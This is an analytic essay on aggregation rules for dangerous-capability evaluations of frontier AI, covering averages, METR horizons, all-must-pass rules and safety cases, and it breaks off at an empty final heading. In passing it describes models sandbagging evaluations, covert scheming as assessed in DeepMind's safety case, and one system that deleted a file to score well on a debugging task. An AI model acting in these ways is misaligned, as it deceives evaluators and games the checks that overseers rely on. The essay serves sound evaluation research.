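# Combining Subtask Scores into One Verdict on a Dangerous AI Capability

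## Subtask scores and the single verdict they must support

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or making a pathogen. They can rarely test such an ability as a whole, so they score the model on many smaller tasks and use the scores to decide whether it has the ability. The procedure for turning the scores into one verdict is called an aggregation rule. A developer might average the scores, require the model to pass every task, or count a pass on any single task as enough. These rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

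### Capability thresholds and proxy subtasks

The verdict must settle whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define capability thresholds as reference levels at which access to a model would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Crossing a threshold therefore depends on the model's uplift, which is the difference between what an actor can do with the model and what the actor could already do without it.

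OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' cyber thresholds, which are worded quite differently. OpenAI's High threshold is based on capability. A model meets it if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm, and requires enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The wording of thresholds is also unstable, since OpenAI was rewriting its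 framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Shah and colleagues give two reasons why nobody tests for the threshold directly. The first is that thresholds are abstract. Before testing whether a model can "meaningfully" help an amateur build a biological weapon, someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. The second is that the full test may be unethical or too expensive. A laboratory can't watch an amateur try to build the weapon, but it can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. That test is a proxy subtask, a safe and testable task that stands in for one part of the harmful activity. In other proxies, the model acts as an agent on a realistic job, or people attempt a hard task with and without its help.

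Evaluators concentrate these subtasks on certain parts of the activity. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, assembled a set of representative attacks, and identified the stages that require the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers. Its tests target those stages because a capable model would change the most there. A suite built this way deliberately over-represents the hard parts, and anyone who combines its scores starts from that uneven selection.

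### Why the verdict is a yes or a no

Subtask scores vary by degree, but they must support a threshold determination, which is a single verdict that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. These rules either apply to a model or don't, so a partial score has to be turned into a yes or no. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed there.

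*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the security firm Pattern Labs, notes that evaluation results feed decisions that require clear-cut choices, yet turning many scores into one, or even into a clear scorecard, is difficult and depends on the threat in question. For example, there is no general answer to whether a model that succeeds at 5 per cent of the tasks is dangerous, but 5 per cent could be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of targets. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to debate the threshold while they design the test, so that little is left to dispute once results arrive. It would make sense to settle the aggregation rule in advance too, because anyone who has already seen the scores can pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

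### The inability safety case, level by level

When the verdict is "not crossed", the developer usually makes an inability argument, arguing that the model is safe because it could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. A control argument relies instead on safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument on the model's good behaviour. Any of the three can form the core of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a document that gives a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Nuclear power and aviation already use such documents for "go/no go" decisions.

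*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for an inability case for cyberattacks. The template is a tree of claims, where each claim rests on narrower ones, down to claims that a test result can support directly.

The top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues keep it qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold. They divide the risk into domains: cyber; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which evaluators can list and test for, and novel attacks, which evaluators cannot. For novel attacks, the developer has to rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and the ability to take the system offline quickly.

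The template then divides conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In its main example, the actor is a technical non-expert, perhaps a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the system cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot enable basic attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. This holds only if the attacks that are harder for people are also harder for models, which may not be true of every model.

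The template then has two suites of proxy tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text. Each suite has a performance threshold tied to what actors of different tiers can do. Ideally, evaluators should determine that threshold by testing how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search.

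Then the developer chooses evaluation settings. The model can work alone, work with a human who offers hints, or assist human participants in an uplift study. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests as well as human studies because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent on top of the model, and the agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

The results are at the bottom, such as a claim that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite. The developer must also show that the test drew out everything the model can do. It may not have if evaluators put too little work into prompts, tools and further training, or if the model underperformed on purpose, which the field calls sandbagging.

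Results must be combined at nearly every branch of this tree. Near the top the rule is strict, and the safety claim fails if the system can carry out even one risk model. Even if each domain passes, someone must still show that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one, which the template lists as a separate claim. Lower down the rules are looser. A suite holds many challenges, and the template gives a threshold for the suite's score but no formula for calculating that score. The step from two suites to one risk model is also ambiguous. Goemans and colleagues call the tasks adequate if failure to beat the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. This could mean that failing one suite, such as discovery, is enough to clear the risk model, or that the system must fail at both discovery and exploitation. If a system is poor at finding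 flaws but excellent at exploiting them, the risk model is cleared under the first reading but not the second.

Goemans and colleagues warn that, because of interaction effects, combining scores within or between suites may fail to represent the full breadth of real-world capability. They do not spell out a mechanism, but separate scores could mislead in either direction. Suppose one suite tests whether the model can find a flaw and the other tests whether it can exploit a flaw it is given. In a real attack, the model could learn from a failed exploit what sort of flaw to look for next. Neither suite allows this, so separate scores would understate its capability. They would overstate the capability of a model that handles short tasks well but loses track of what it is doing over a long one. Goemans and colleagues suggest external validation of the tasks as supporting evidence. That should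 catch badly chosen tasks, but it seems less likely to catch an effect that appears only when the tasks run together.

The template also simplifies by treating each claim as either true or false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried assigning probabilities to a small fragment of the template with seven components, all of which had to hold. Confidence in the whole falls with each added component, so to be 95 per cent confident in it they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each one. With 95 per cent confidence in each, they would have had only about 70 per cent confidence in the whole. These figures assume that the seven claims are independent, and they measure confidence in the argument rather than the model's chance of completing an attack.

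### Steps that all have to work, and routes where one is enough

Behind every aggregation rule lies an assumption about how the subtasks fit together in the real activity. There are two basic structures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical cyberattack as a chain of steps in which attackers identify targets and vulnerabilities, develop and deploy the means of attack, and keep their access long enough to steal or destroy what they came for. The attack fails if any step fails, so the steps form an AND structure. In an OR structure, any one of several routes is enough. Anterola and colleagues use both structures in a single model of cyberattacks. An intruder can get in by phishing or by exploiting a vulnerability, so the model calculates the chance of entry as one minus the chance that both routes fail. The phases of the whole attack must all succeed, so the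 model multiplies their probabilities.

The requirements for subtask results reverse when an evaluator wants to show that a model lacks a capability. To show that the model cannot complete a chain of required steps, the evaluator needs to find only one step it cannot do. To show that it cannot succeed by any of several alternative routes, the evaluator must show that it fails on all of them. An evaluator who mistakes alternatives for a chain will clear a model after one failure, even though it could succeed by another route. Treating a chain as a set of alternatives raises an alarm over a model that can do only one of the required steps.

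Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme, meaning that it cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, assumes that scheming requires two abilities. These are stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of the model's own circumstances. A model that lacked either would then be safe. Six outside reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), disputed that both are needed. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and to a bad software deployment in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither required stealth, only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls. Both cases are imperfect stand-ins for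 a scheming model because they were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as severe. The CrowdStrike case alone still shows that severe harm may not require stealth. If it doesn't, a failed stealth test is much weaker evidence of safety than DeepMind's case needs.

In misuse, a human attacker and a model can divide the steps of the chain between them, so a step that the model fails blocks the activity only if the attacker cannot do it either. The bottleneck step is the one that the attacker cannot do unaided and that therefore limits the whole activity.

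### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold determination can be wrong in two ways. Evaluators can conclude that the model lacks a capability it has (a false verdict of inability) or that it has a capability it lacks (a false alarm).

Gekker and colleagues describe the harms of erring in either direction. Missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions that carry significant risk. A test that is too strict can put needless constraints on a model, deny people its benefits and, less obviously, reduce trust in the evaluation, so that fewer people listen when the danger is real.

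A false verdict of inability mostly harms the victims of an attack that the model made possible, who had no say in the test, whereas a false alarm delays the developer, reduces its revenue and makes its customers wait. Even warranted caution can cause delays. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it has held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar split over the thresholds that decide which companies face an audit, with some stakeholders preferring burdensome audits of safe companies to thin audits of dangerous ones, and others preferring the reverse.

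This matters for aggregation because the developer, who bears the consequences of false alarms, often picks the tests as well. Goemans and colleagues list as a weakness of their own template that evaluators may have incentives to choose tasks on which the system does badly. The same incentive can affect the choice of aggregation rule, where it is harder to spot because the tasks and scores don't change. A false verdict of inability is also the error that leaves the least protection in place, because a developer who believes the model would be harmless without safeguards has little reason to build any.

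### An invented example

We can compare the rules on fixed numbers using two models and one would-be attacker, all fictional. The harmful activity requires five steps, S1 to S5, and none can be bypassed. Each success rate in the table is the share of attempts at that step that succeed when the earlier steps are already complete. The numbers are made up.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
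| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The actor, working alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The actor succeeds nine times in ten at every step except S3, their bottleneck step, where they succeed one time in twenty. Model A is also strong at the other four steps and weak at S3. Model B almost always succeeds at S3 but fails more often than not at S1, S2, S4 and S5. For each model, a developer has to turn a row of five numbers into a yes or a no, with or without the actor's row for comparison.

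## Averages and weighted scores

The most familiar way to combine five subtask scores into one is to average them. An average is a compensatory rule, which means that a high score on one subtask can make up for a low score on another. Some kinds of average allow more of this compensation than others.

### The plain, weighted and geometric means

The plain mean is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are. Model A's five success rates add up to 3.60, so its plain mean is 0.72. Model B's add up to 2.15, for a mean of 0.43. Under any cutoff between those two means, Model A counts as capable and Model B does not.

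This ranking is backwards for the actor in the example, who needs a model mainly for S3, where Model B is stronger. S3 carries a fifth of the weight in the plain mean, so Model B's 0.95 adds only 0.19 to its score. The other four-fifths falls on steps where the actor has little use for a model.

An evaluator who knows this can use a weighted mean, which multiplies each score x by a weight w before adding:

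$$\text{weighted mean} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The weights add up to 1, and the plain mean gives every step the same weight. If S3 has weight w and the other four steps share the rest equally, Model A scores 0.875 − 0.775w and Model B scores 0.30 + 0.65w. Model B scores higher than Model A only when w is above about 0.40, which is twice the weight S3 has in the plain mean.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

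$$\text{geometric mean} = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n}$$

OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building the kind of index that ranks countries, compares plain and geometric means using two countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have a plain mean of 6, although conditions in the two countries are very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Losing a point on any indicator lowers a plain mean by the same amount. In a geometric mean with equal weights, halving one score cancels out doubling another, so a very low score lowers the result much more than it would in a plain mean.

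Model A's geometric mean is 0.57, well below its plain mean, because of its 0.10 at S3. Model B's is also below its plain mean, at 0.38, because it has four low scores. The gap is narrower than with plain means, but Model A still leads. Low scores pull the geometric mean down sharply, so an evaluator looking for models like Model B would want a rule that gives more weight to a single high score. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026), which scores how critical a company's computer systems are, uses a rule called a weighted soft maximum. It takes the geometric mean of the shortfalls (1 − x) and subtracts the result from 1, so that one very high score pulls the total up. Model A still leads under this rule because it has four high scores and Model B has only one.

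| Rule | Model A, equal weights | Model B, equal weights | Weight on S3 above which Model B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.72 | 0.43 | about 40% |
| Geometric mean | 0.57 | 0.38 | about 32% |
| Soft maximum | 0.83 | 0.59 | about 39% |

Another problem with the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), which proposes a readiness score for AI agents, avoids this by including a small floor value in the calculation. The size of the floor can greatly affect the score. If Model A failed every attempt at S3, which could easily happen in a short test, a floor of 0.01 would give it a score of 0.36, just under Model B's, and a floor of 0.001 would give it 0.23.

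Changing the weights can fix the ranking of these two models, but no set of weights works for every pair. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves this for weighted means. The proof uses a system that is perfect at everything except one critical component, where it scores zero. Its weighted mean is 1 minus the weight of that component, so it outranks any system that scores slightly less than that on every component. With 40 per cent of the weight on S3, a model that could never do S3 could score 0.60 and beat a model that succeeds 59 per cent of the time at every step. The paper concludes that a composite score may rank systems that already meet a critical requirement but cannot establish that they meet it.

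### METR's protocol of March 2024

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for turning results on many tasks into one number. METR now uses a different formula, but the protocol gives the steps of the calculation and the reasons for them.

The protocol sorts computer tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with level L covering tasks that take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. Level 0 consists of quick questions and small coding jobs. Level 3 includes making a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email. Level 6 includes finding a vulnerability in a network and writing a worm that turns the network into a botnet.

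The evaluator runs the model on each task several times and averages the runs to get a success rate for that task. They then average the rates within each level and add up the seven level averages to get a total, which is also called L. The last step converts the total into a "horizon" H, in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

METR illustrates this with four invented profiles:

| Level | Time for a person | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Profile 4 |
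|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total L | | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Horizon H | | 1.7 hours | 8.2 hours | 9.4 hours | 2.8 hours |

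Profile 1 adds up to 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. Raising 4 to that power gives about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. This is the task length at which the model's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones, assuming it always succeeds at tasks under a minute and never succeeds at tasks over 256 hours.

Adding 0.1 to the success rate at any level multiplies the horizon by about 1.15, whether the tasks take two minutes or a month. This is why profile 4's horizon is only about a third of profile 2's, although the model in profile 2 never completes anything longer than 16 hours. The model in profile 4 completes 20 per cent of the month-long tasks and 30 per cent of the week-long ones, but its failures on tasks of under an hour more than cancel these successes. METR says that evaluators should treat profile 4 as a warning sign and assume its score is misleading. The score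 alone doesn't reveal the problem, so the protocol has evaluators check separately that success rates fall as tasks get harder and that a few tasks don't dominate the score.

That check matters because the protocol uses the horizon for something close to an inability argument. METR did not think it could defend a full mapping from scores to precautions, but it offered one cautious bound. If a model's horizon is below one hour, even scaling the model up fourfold seems unlikely to create more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. A very uneven model could have a horizon below one hour and still complete some much longer tasks. For example, success rates of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 from level 0 to level 6 total 2.9, which gives a horizon of 56 minutes, even though the model completes one in five of the month-long tasks.

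METR averages task scores because taking the maximum, or looking only at some of the tasks, is much noisier and more likely to mislead if the model has memorised one task. It averages within each level before adding the levels together so that each level keeps a fixed total weight. This lets METR add easier or harder tasks to the suite without changing a model's expected score or moving the thresholds.

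These seem to me like good reasons if the aim is to measure general ability, and that was the aim.

The protocol targets systems that could cause harm autonomously, without a human as the bottleneck, and METR expected the first such systems to be fairly general. METR acknowledges that a model could be very dangerous without reaching any threshold in the suite, for example if it is extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using a computer. The protocol cannot detect a model like Model B, whose danger comes from one narrow skill combined with a human partner.

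### Reading a level off a success curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* also sorts tasks by difficulty, but it doesn't add up the levels. (Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is the security firm behind Gekker and colleagues' paper.) The evaluator plots the success rate at each level and chooses a rate in advance, such as 10 per cent. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate. Irregular accepts that this discards information, but argues that decision-makers often need one number.

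On METR's profiles, a 10 per cent cutoff gives a very different ranking. Profile 4 never falls below 20 per cent, so it goes to the top of the scale, whereas profile 2 falls below the cutoff between levels 4 and 5. Profile 3 is hard to place because its success rate drops to 5 per cent at level 5 and rises to 10 per cent at level 6. Irregular expects success to decline as difficulty rises, but real results may not decline so steadily at the hardest levels. METR's suite had only one or two tasks at each of its top two levels.

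The method applies to one skill at a time, so it would give a separate level for each step from S1 to S5 instead of a single number. The evaluator would then compare those levels with sets of minimum requirements. According to Irregular, attackers can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of capabilities, and a model poses the risk if it meets any one set of requirements. An evaluator who wrote a set for an actor needing help only with S3 would flag Model B.

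METR's current measure, the time horizon, also comes from a curve. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model would complete half the time. It does not mean that the model can work alone for that long, a misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in January. METR fits the results on about 230 tasks to this curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed how much the horizon changes under other reasonable choices. It focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

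| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake that had flattened the curves | up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other plausible curves | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Counting only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, with great uncertainty |
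| Dropping the weights for task families | less than 10% either way |

Most of these changes lower the 50 per cent horizon, but many of them raise the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. The same change could therefore move a developer further from a threshold based on the 50 per cent horizon and closer to one based on the 80 per cent horizon.

In one experiment in the review, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. One curve has to fit all the tasks, so surprising failures on easy tasks make it flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50 per cent. This can't happen with a weighted mean, because raising a score never lowers it.

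METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any modelling choice, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The drop for Opus 4.6 on private tasks came almost entirely from a benchmark of five tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have a measured human time. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on an online forum, counts only 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. Because the task topics were public, a developer could train towards them, perhaps unintentionally.

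The choice of tasks also determines which weaknesses a score can show. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's newest tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them. This looks like Model A's profile, strong on most things and close to zero on one, which a single average over coding and judgement would obscure.

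### Where the weights come from

A plain mean weights every score equally, even if nobody intended it to. The OECD handbook points out that equal weighting is a choice, and that it can favour the group with the most indicators. Suppose a suite has four tests for each of S1, S2, S4 and S5 but only one for S3, because S3 is hard to test safely. If each test gives its subtask's rate from the table, a plain mean over all 17 tests gives S3 less than 6 per cent of the weight. Model A's score rises to 0.83 and Model B's falls to 0.34.

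One remedy is to give less weight to tasks that resemble each other. The protocol of 2024 suggests letting the total weight of a family of similar tasks grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks in it. For its time horizons, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The OECD handbook cautions that correlated measures aren't necessarily similar. Across countries, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the two could still measure different things.

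Weights can also depend on difficulty. METR's protocol gave each level the same weight, which assumes that the levels are evenly spaced for a model because they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this relationship on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for models hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of the tasks in the 2024 protocol, levels 1 and 2 overlap substantially, and adding their scores partly counts the same ability twice.

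Weighting subtasks by relevance to the threat seems the most natural choice for a threshold determination, but METR's protocol did not do this, which METR listed as a limitation. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on measuring general intelligence in AI, suggests reporting an equally weighted score next to one that favours the most central abilities. A difference of more than 10 percentage points would flag an uneven model. The paper's own example of an uneven model scores 68 per cent with equal weights and 71 to 76 per cent with weights that favour central abilities, so it would not trigger the flag. Model B would, because its score rises from 0.43 to 0.56 when the weight on S3 goes from 20 to 40 per cent.

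If nobody can derive the weights from a threat model, experts can supply them. The OECD handbook describes a method in which each expert distributes a fixed budget of points over the indicators, which works for at most 10 to 12 of them. In another, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare indicators in pairs and say how many times more important one is than the other. Their answers can be inconsistent, and experts may give weight to what they think politicians have neglected instead of what matters most. The handbook applies several methods to an index of technology in 23 countries. Technology exports get 6 per cent of the weight from a statistical method and 21 per cent from the pairwise comparisons, and South Korea moves from fifth place to second. Finland ranks first under every method. Similarly, the choice of weights probably matters least for an AI model that is strong at every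 step and most for uneven ones like Model A and Model B.

### When one score may offset another

The OECD handbook requires indicators to be preferentially independent before they are added up. This means that the rate at which a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another must not depend on the values of the remaining indicators. Air pollution breaks this condition because acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Cyberattacks with alternative routes can also break it. Suppose an intruder can either write a phishing email and then get past a login check, or find a vulnerability and then exploit it. The value of better phishing relative to better vulnerability-finding then depends on whether the model can write exploits.

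Even where the condition holds, the weights have to express the right rate of exchange between components. People usually choose weights to show each component's importance, but the OECD handbook explains that weights in a mean are trade-offs. If S3 has a weight of 0.40 and the other steps 0.15 each, a gain of 0.10 at S3 makes up for a loss of about 0.27 at S1. No fixed rate fits the example. If Model B got worse at S1, the actor would not care, because they can do S1 themselves. If a model had to work alone and could never do S3, no improvement at S1 would help it.

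Averaging makes most sense when the subtasks are repeated samples of one ability. If a model attempts twenty similar challenges in finding vulnerabilities, some of its failures will be bad luck, and the mean is a better estimate of its ability than any single result. Averaging makes much less sense across different steps of an attack, where success at one step does not make up for failure at another. The OECD handbook says that if a gain in one component cannot make up for a loss in another, neither the plain nor the geometric mean is suitable. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* uses a geometric mean but adds conditions that override it. An agent that triggers a prohibited-use condition gets a score below the level needed for review, however good its other results are.

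*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard where users can switch between an average and a worst-case score. The dashboard scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, sorted into the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The scores measure how safely a model behaves, not what it can do, so higher is better. Each model is tested on every item in several wordings and in a simulated workplace scenario. The average view counts all of these versions, while the worst-case view takes the lowest score for each item and averages those.

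Scores fall by 14 to 37 points in the worst-case view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 loses the least, going from 88 to 73, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct loses the most, going from 72 to 36. The Llama model is level with Google's Gemma 4 31B on average but 14 points behind in the worst-case view. The worst-case view is still compensatory, since good results on some items can make up for terrible results on others. In a capability test, the equivalent would be to take the highest score on each item, because an attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works.

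The dashboard also has a slider that brings in capability. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c from an outside index, in a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = s^{1-w}(100 - c)^{w}$$

With w at one half, a model with a safety score of 81 and a capability score of 36 gets 72. A model that behaves worse but can do less, with scores of 64 and 19, also gets 72. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent.

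## Rules that require every subtask, or any subtask, to be passed

Averages let a good score at one step cancel out a bad score at another. An evaluator who doesn't want that can mark each subtask as passed or failed and base the verdict on which ones were passed. Researchers who study how people choose have long described such decisions. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) gives the example of someone who considers only homes below a certain rent and within a certain distance of work, so a very low rent can't make up for a home being too far away.

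### Four rules applied to the same scores

An all-must-pass rule counts a model as capable only if it passes every subtask. An any-pass rule counts it as capable if it passes at least one. A k-of-n rule lies between the two and requires passes on at least k of the n subtasks, such as a majority of three out of five. Evaluators can also use the minimum score, the model's lowest score on any subtask. If every subtask has the same pass mark, comparing the minimum with that mark gives the same verdict as an all-must-pass rule. The minimum also shows how far a failing model fell short on its weakest subtask.

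With a pass mark of 0.5, Model A passes every subtask except S3, and Model B passes only S3.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks passed | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All-must-pass | Not capable | Not capable |
| Any-pass | Capable | Capable |
| Majority (3 of 5) | Capable | Not capable |
| Minimum score | 0.10 | 0.30 |

No choice of k would flag Model B alone. Requiring one pass flags both models, requiring two, three or four flags only Model A, and requiring five flags neither. Counting passes ignores which subtasks the model passed, and the actor in the example cares mostly about S3. Ranking the models by their minimum score does put Model B ahead, but only because its lowest scores are higher than Model A's lowest score, which has nothing to do with what the actor needs. This ranking also makes the all-must-pass verdict sensitive to the pass mark, since a mark of 0.2 would flag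 Model B and clear Model A.

Adding subtasks can only move the verdict towards "not capable" under an all-must-pass rule, because each one gives the model another chance to fail, and towards "capable" under an any-pass rule. A developer who wanted to clear a model under an all-must-pass rule could do so by adding one subtask that no current model can pass.

### The weakest-link argument

The usual defence of an all-must-pass rule is that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If a harmful activity requires a certain step and the model cannot do that step, the model cannot do the activity, however good it is at everything else. This argument has three premises:

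- Every route to the harm goes through the step.
- The attacker cannot buy the step, hand it to someone else or skip it.
- The subtask fairly measures whether the model can do the step.

An evaluator has to know all the routes to a harm to know that every route goes through a given step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to the testing practices of leading AI developers, distinguishes testing whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon from testing whether it can help someone steal one. A model that is useless in the laboratory fails a necessary step in building the weapon, but a thief may not need the laboratory. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case similarly objected that severe harm may not require stealth.

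Whether an attacker can skip a step depends on who the attacker is. Gekker and colleagues describe a software developer who attacks the critical infrastructure where they work. The developer already knows the target and can act from inside its network, so gathering information from outside is not a critical skill. A model's failure on a reconnaissance test would therefore not rule out this threat. Attackers can also skip a step by buying what it produces. In another of their scenarios, a talented developer uses language models to write advanced ransomware and sells it to several criminals, who then don't need a model that can write malware.

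An attacker can also hand the failed step to a second model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing models one at a time can miss this, because one model may be good at generating ideas and another at implementing them. If an attacker used the better of Models A and B for each step, the pair would pass all five subtasks, with a lowest success rate of 0.80. An all-must-pass rule would clear each model separately but flag the pair. The developer of Model A would not discover this by testing only Model A, especially if a competitor made Model B. An attacker may also be able to do the failed step without any model.

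The third premise concerns the test itself. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Google DeepMind gave its model 30 turns per challenge and allowed one command per turn. Many failures came from simple syntax errors, such as wrong options or invented parameters, which did the most damage in tasks with many steps. A person with some experience could correct many of these errors, and better agent software might too. Other tests understate what a model can do because they run without internet access, which real attackers have. Pass/fail scoring can also understate ability. Gekker and colleagues point out that a system that simulates 90 per cent of a procedure correctly but fails at the last step gets the same zero as a system that understands nothing.

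The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools released later, and it suggests that evaluators could treat results as valid only for a limited time. It also advises testing versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, since a refusal can be mistaken for an inability.

If a model fails a subtask only because the subtask is flawed, its average score drops a little, but an all-must-pass rule can clear it on that failure alone. An any-pass rule has the opposite weakness, because one subtask that is easier than it looks can get a harmless model flagged. Gekker and colleagues cite a debugging task that scored an AI system on whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score.

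Gekker and colleagues recommend that the evaluations in a suite overlap, partly because capable models sometimes fail a test that has hidden assumptions about how to solve it. This suggests that an evaluator could give each necessary step several overlapping tests, count the step as failed only if the model fails all of them, and then apply the all-must-pass rule to the steps. That protects against a single unfair test, but not against wrongly treating a step as necessary.

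### Alternative routes and cut sets

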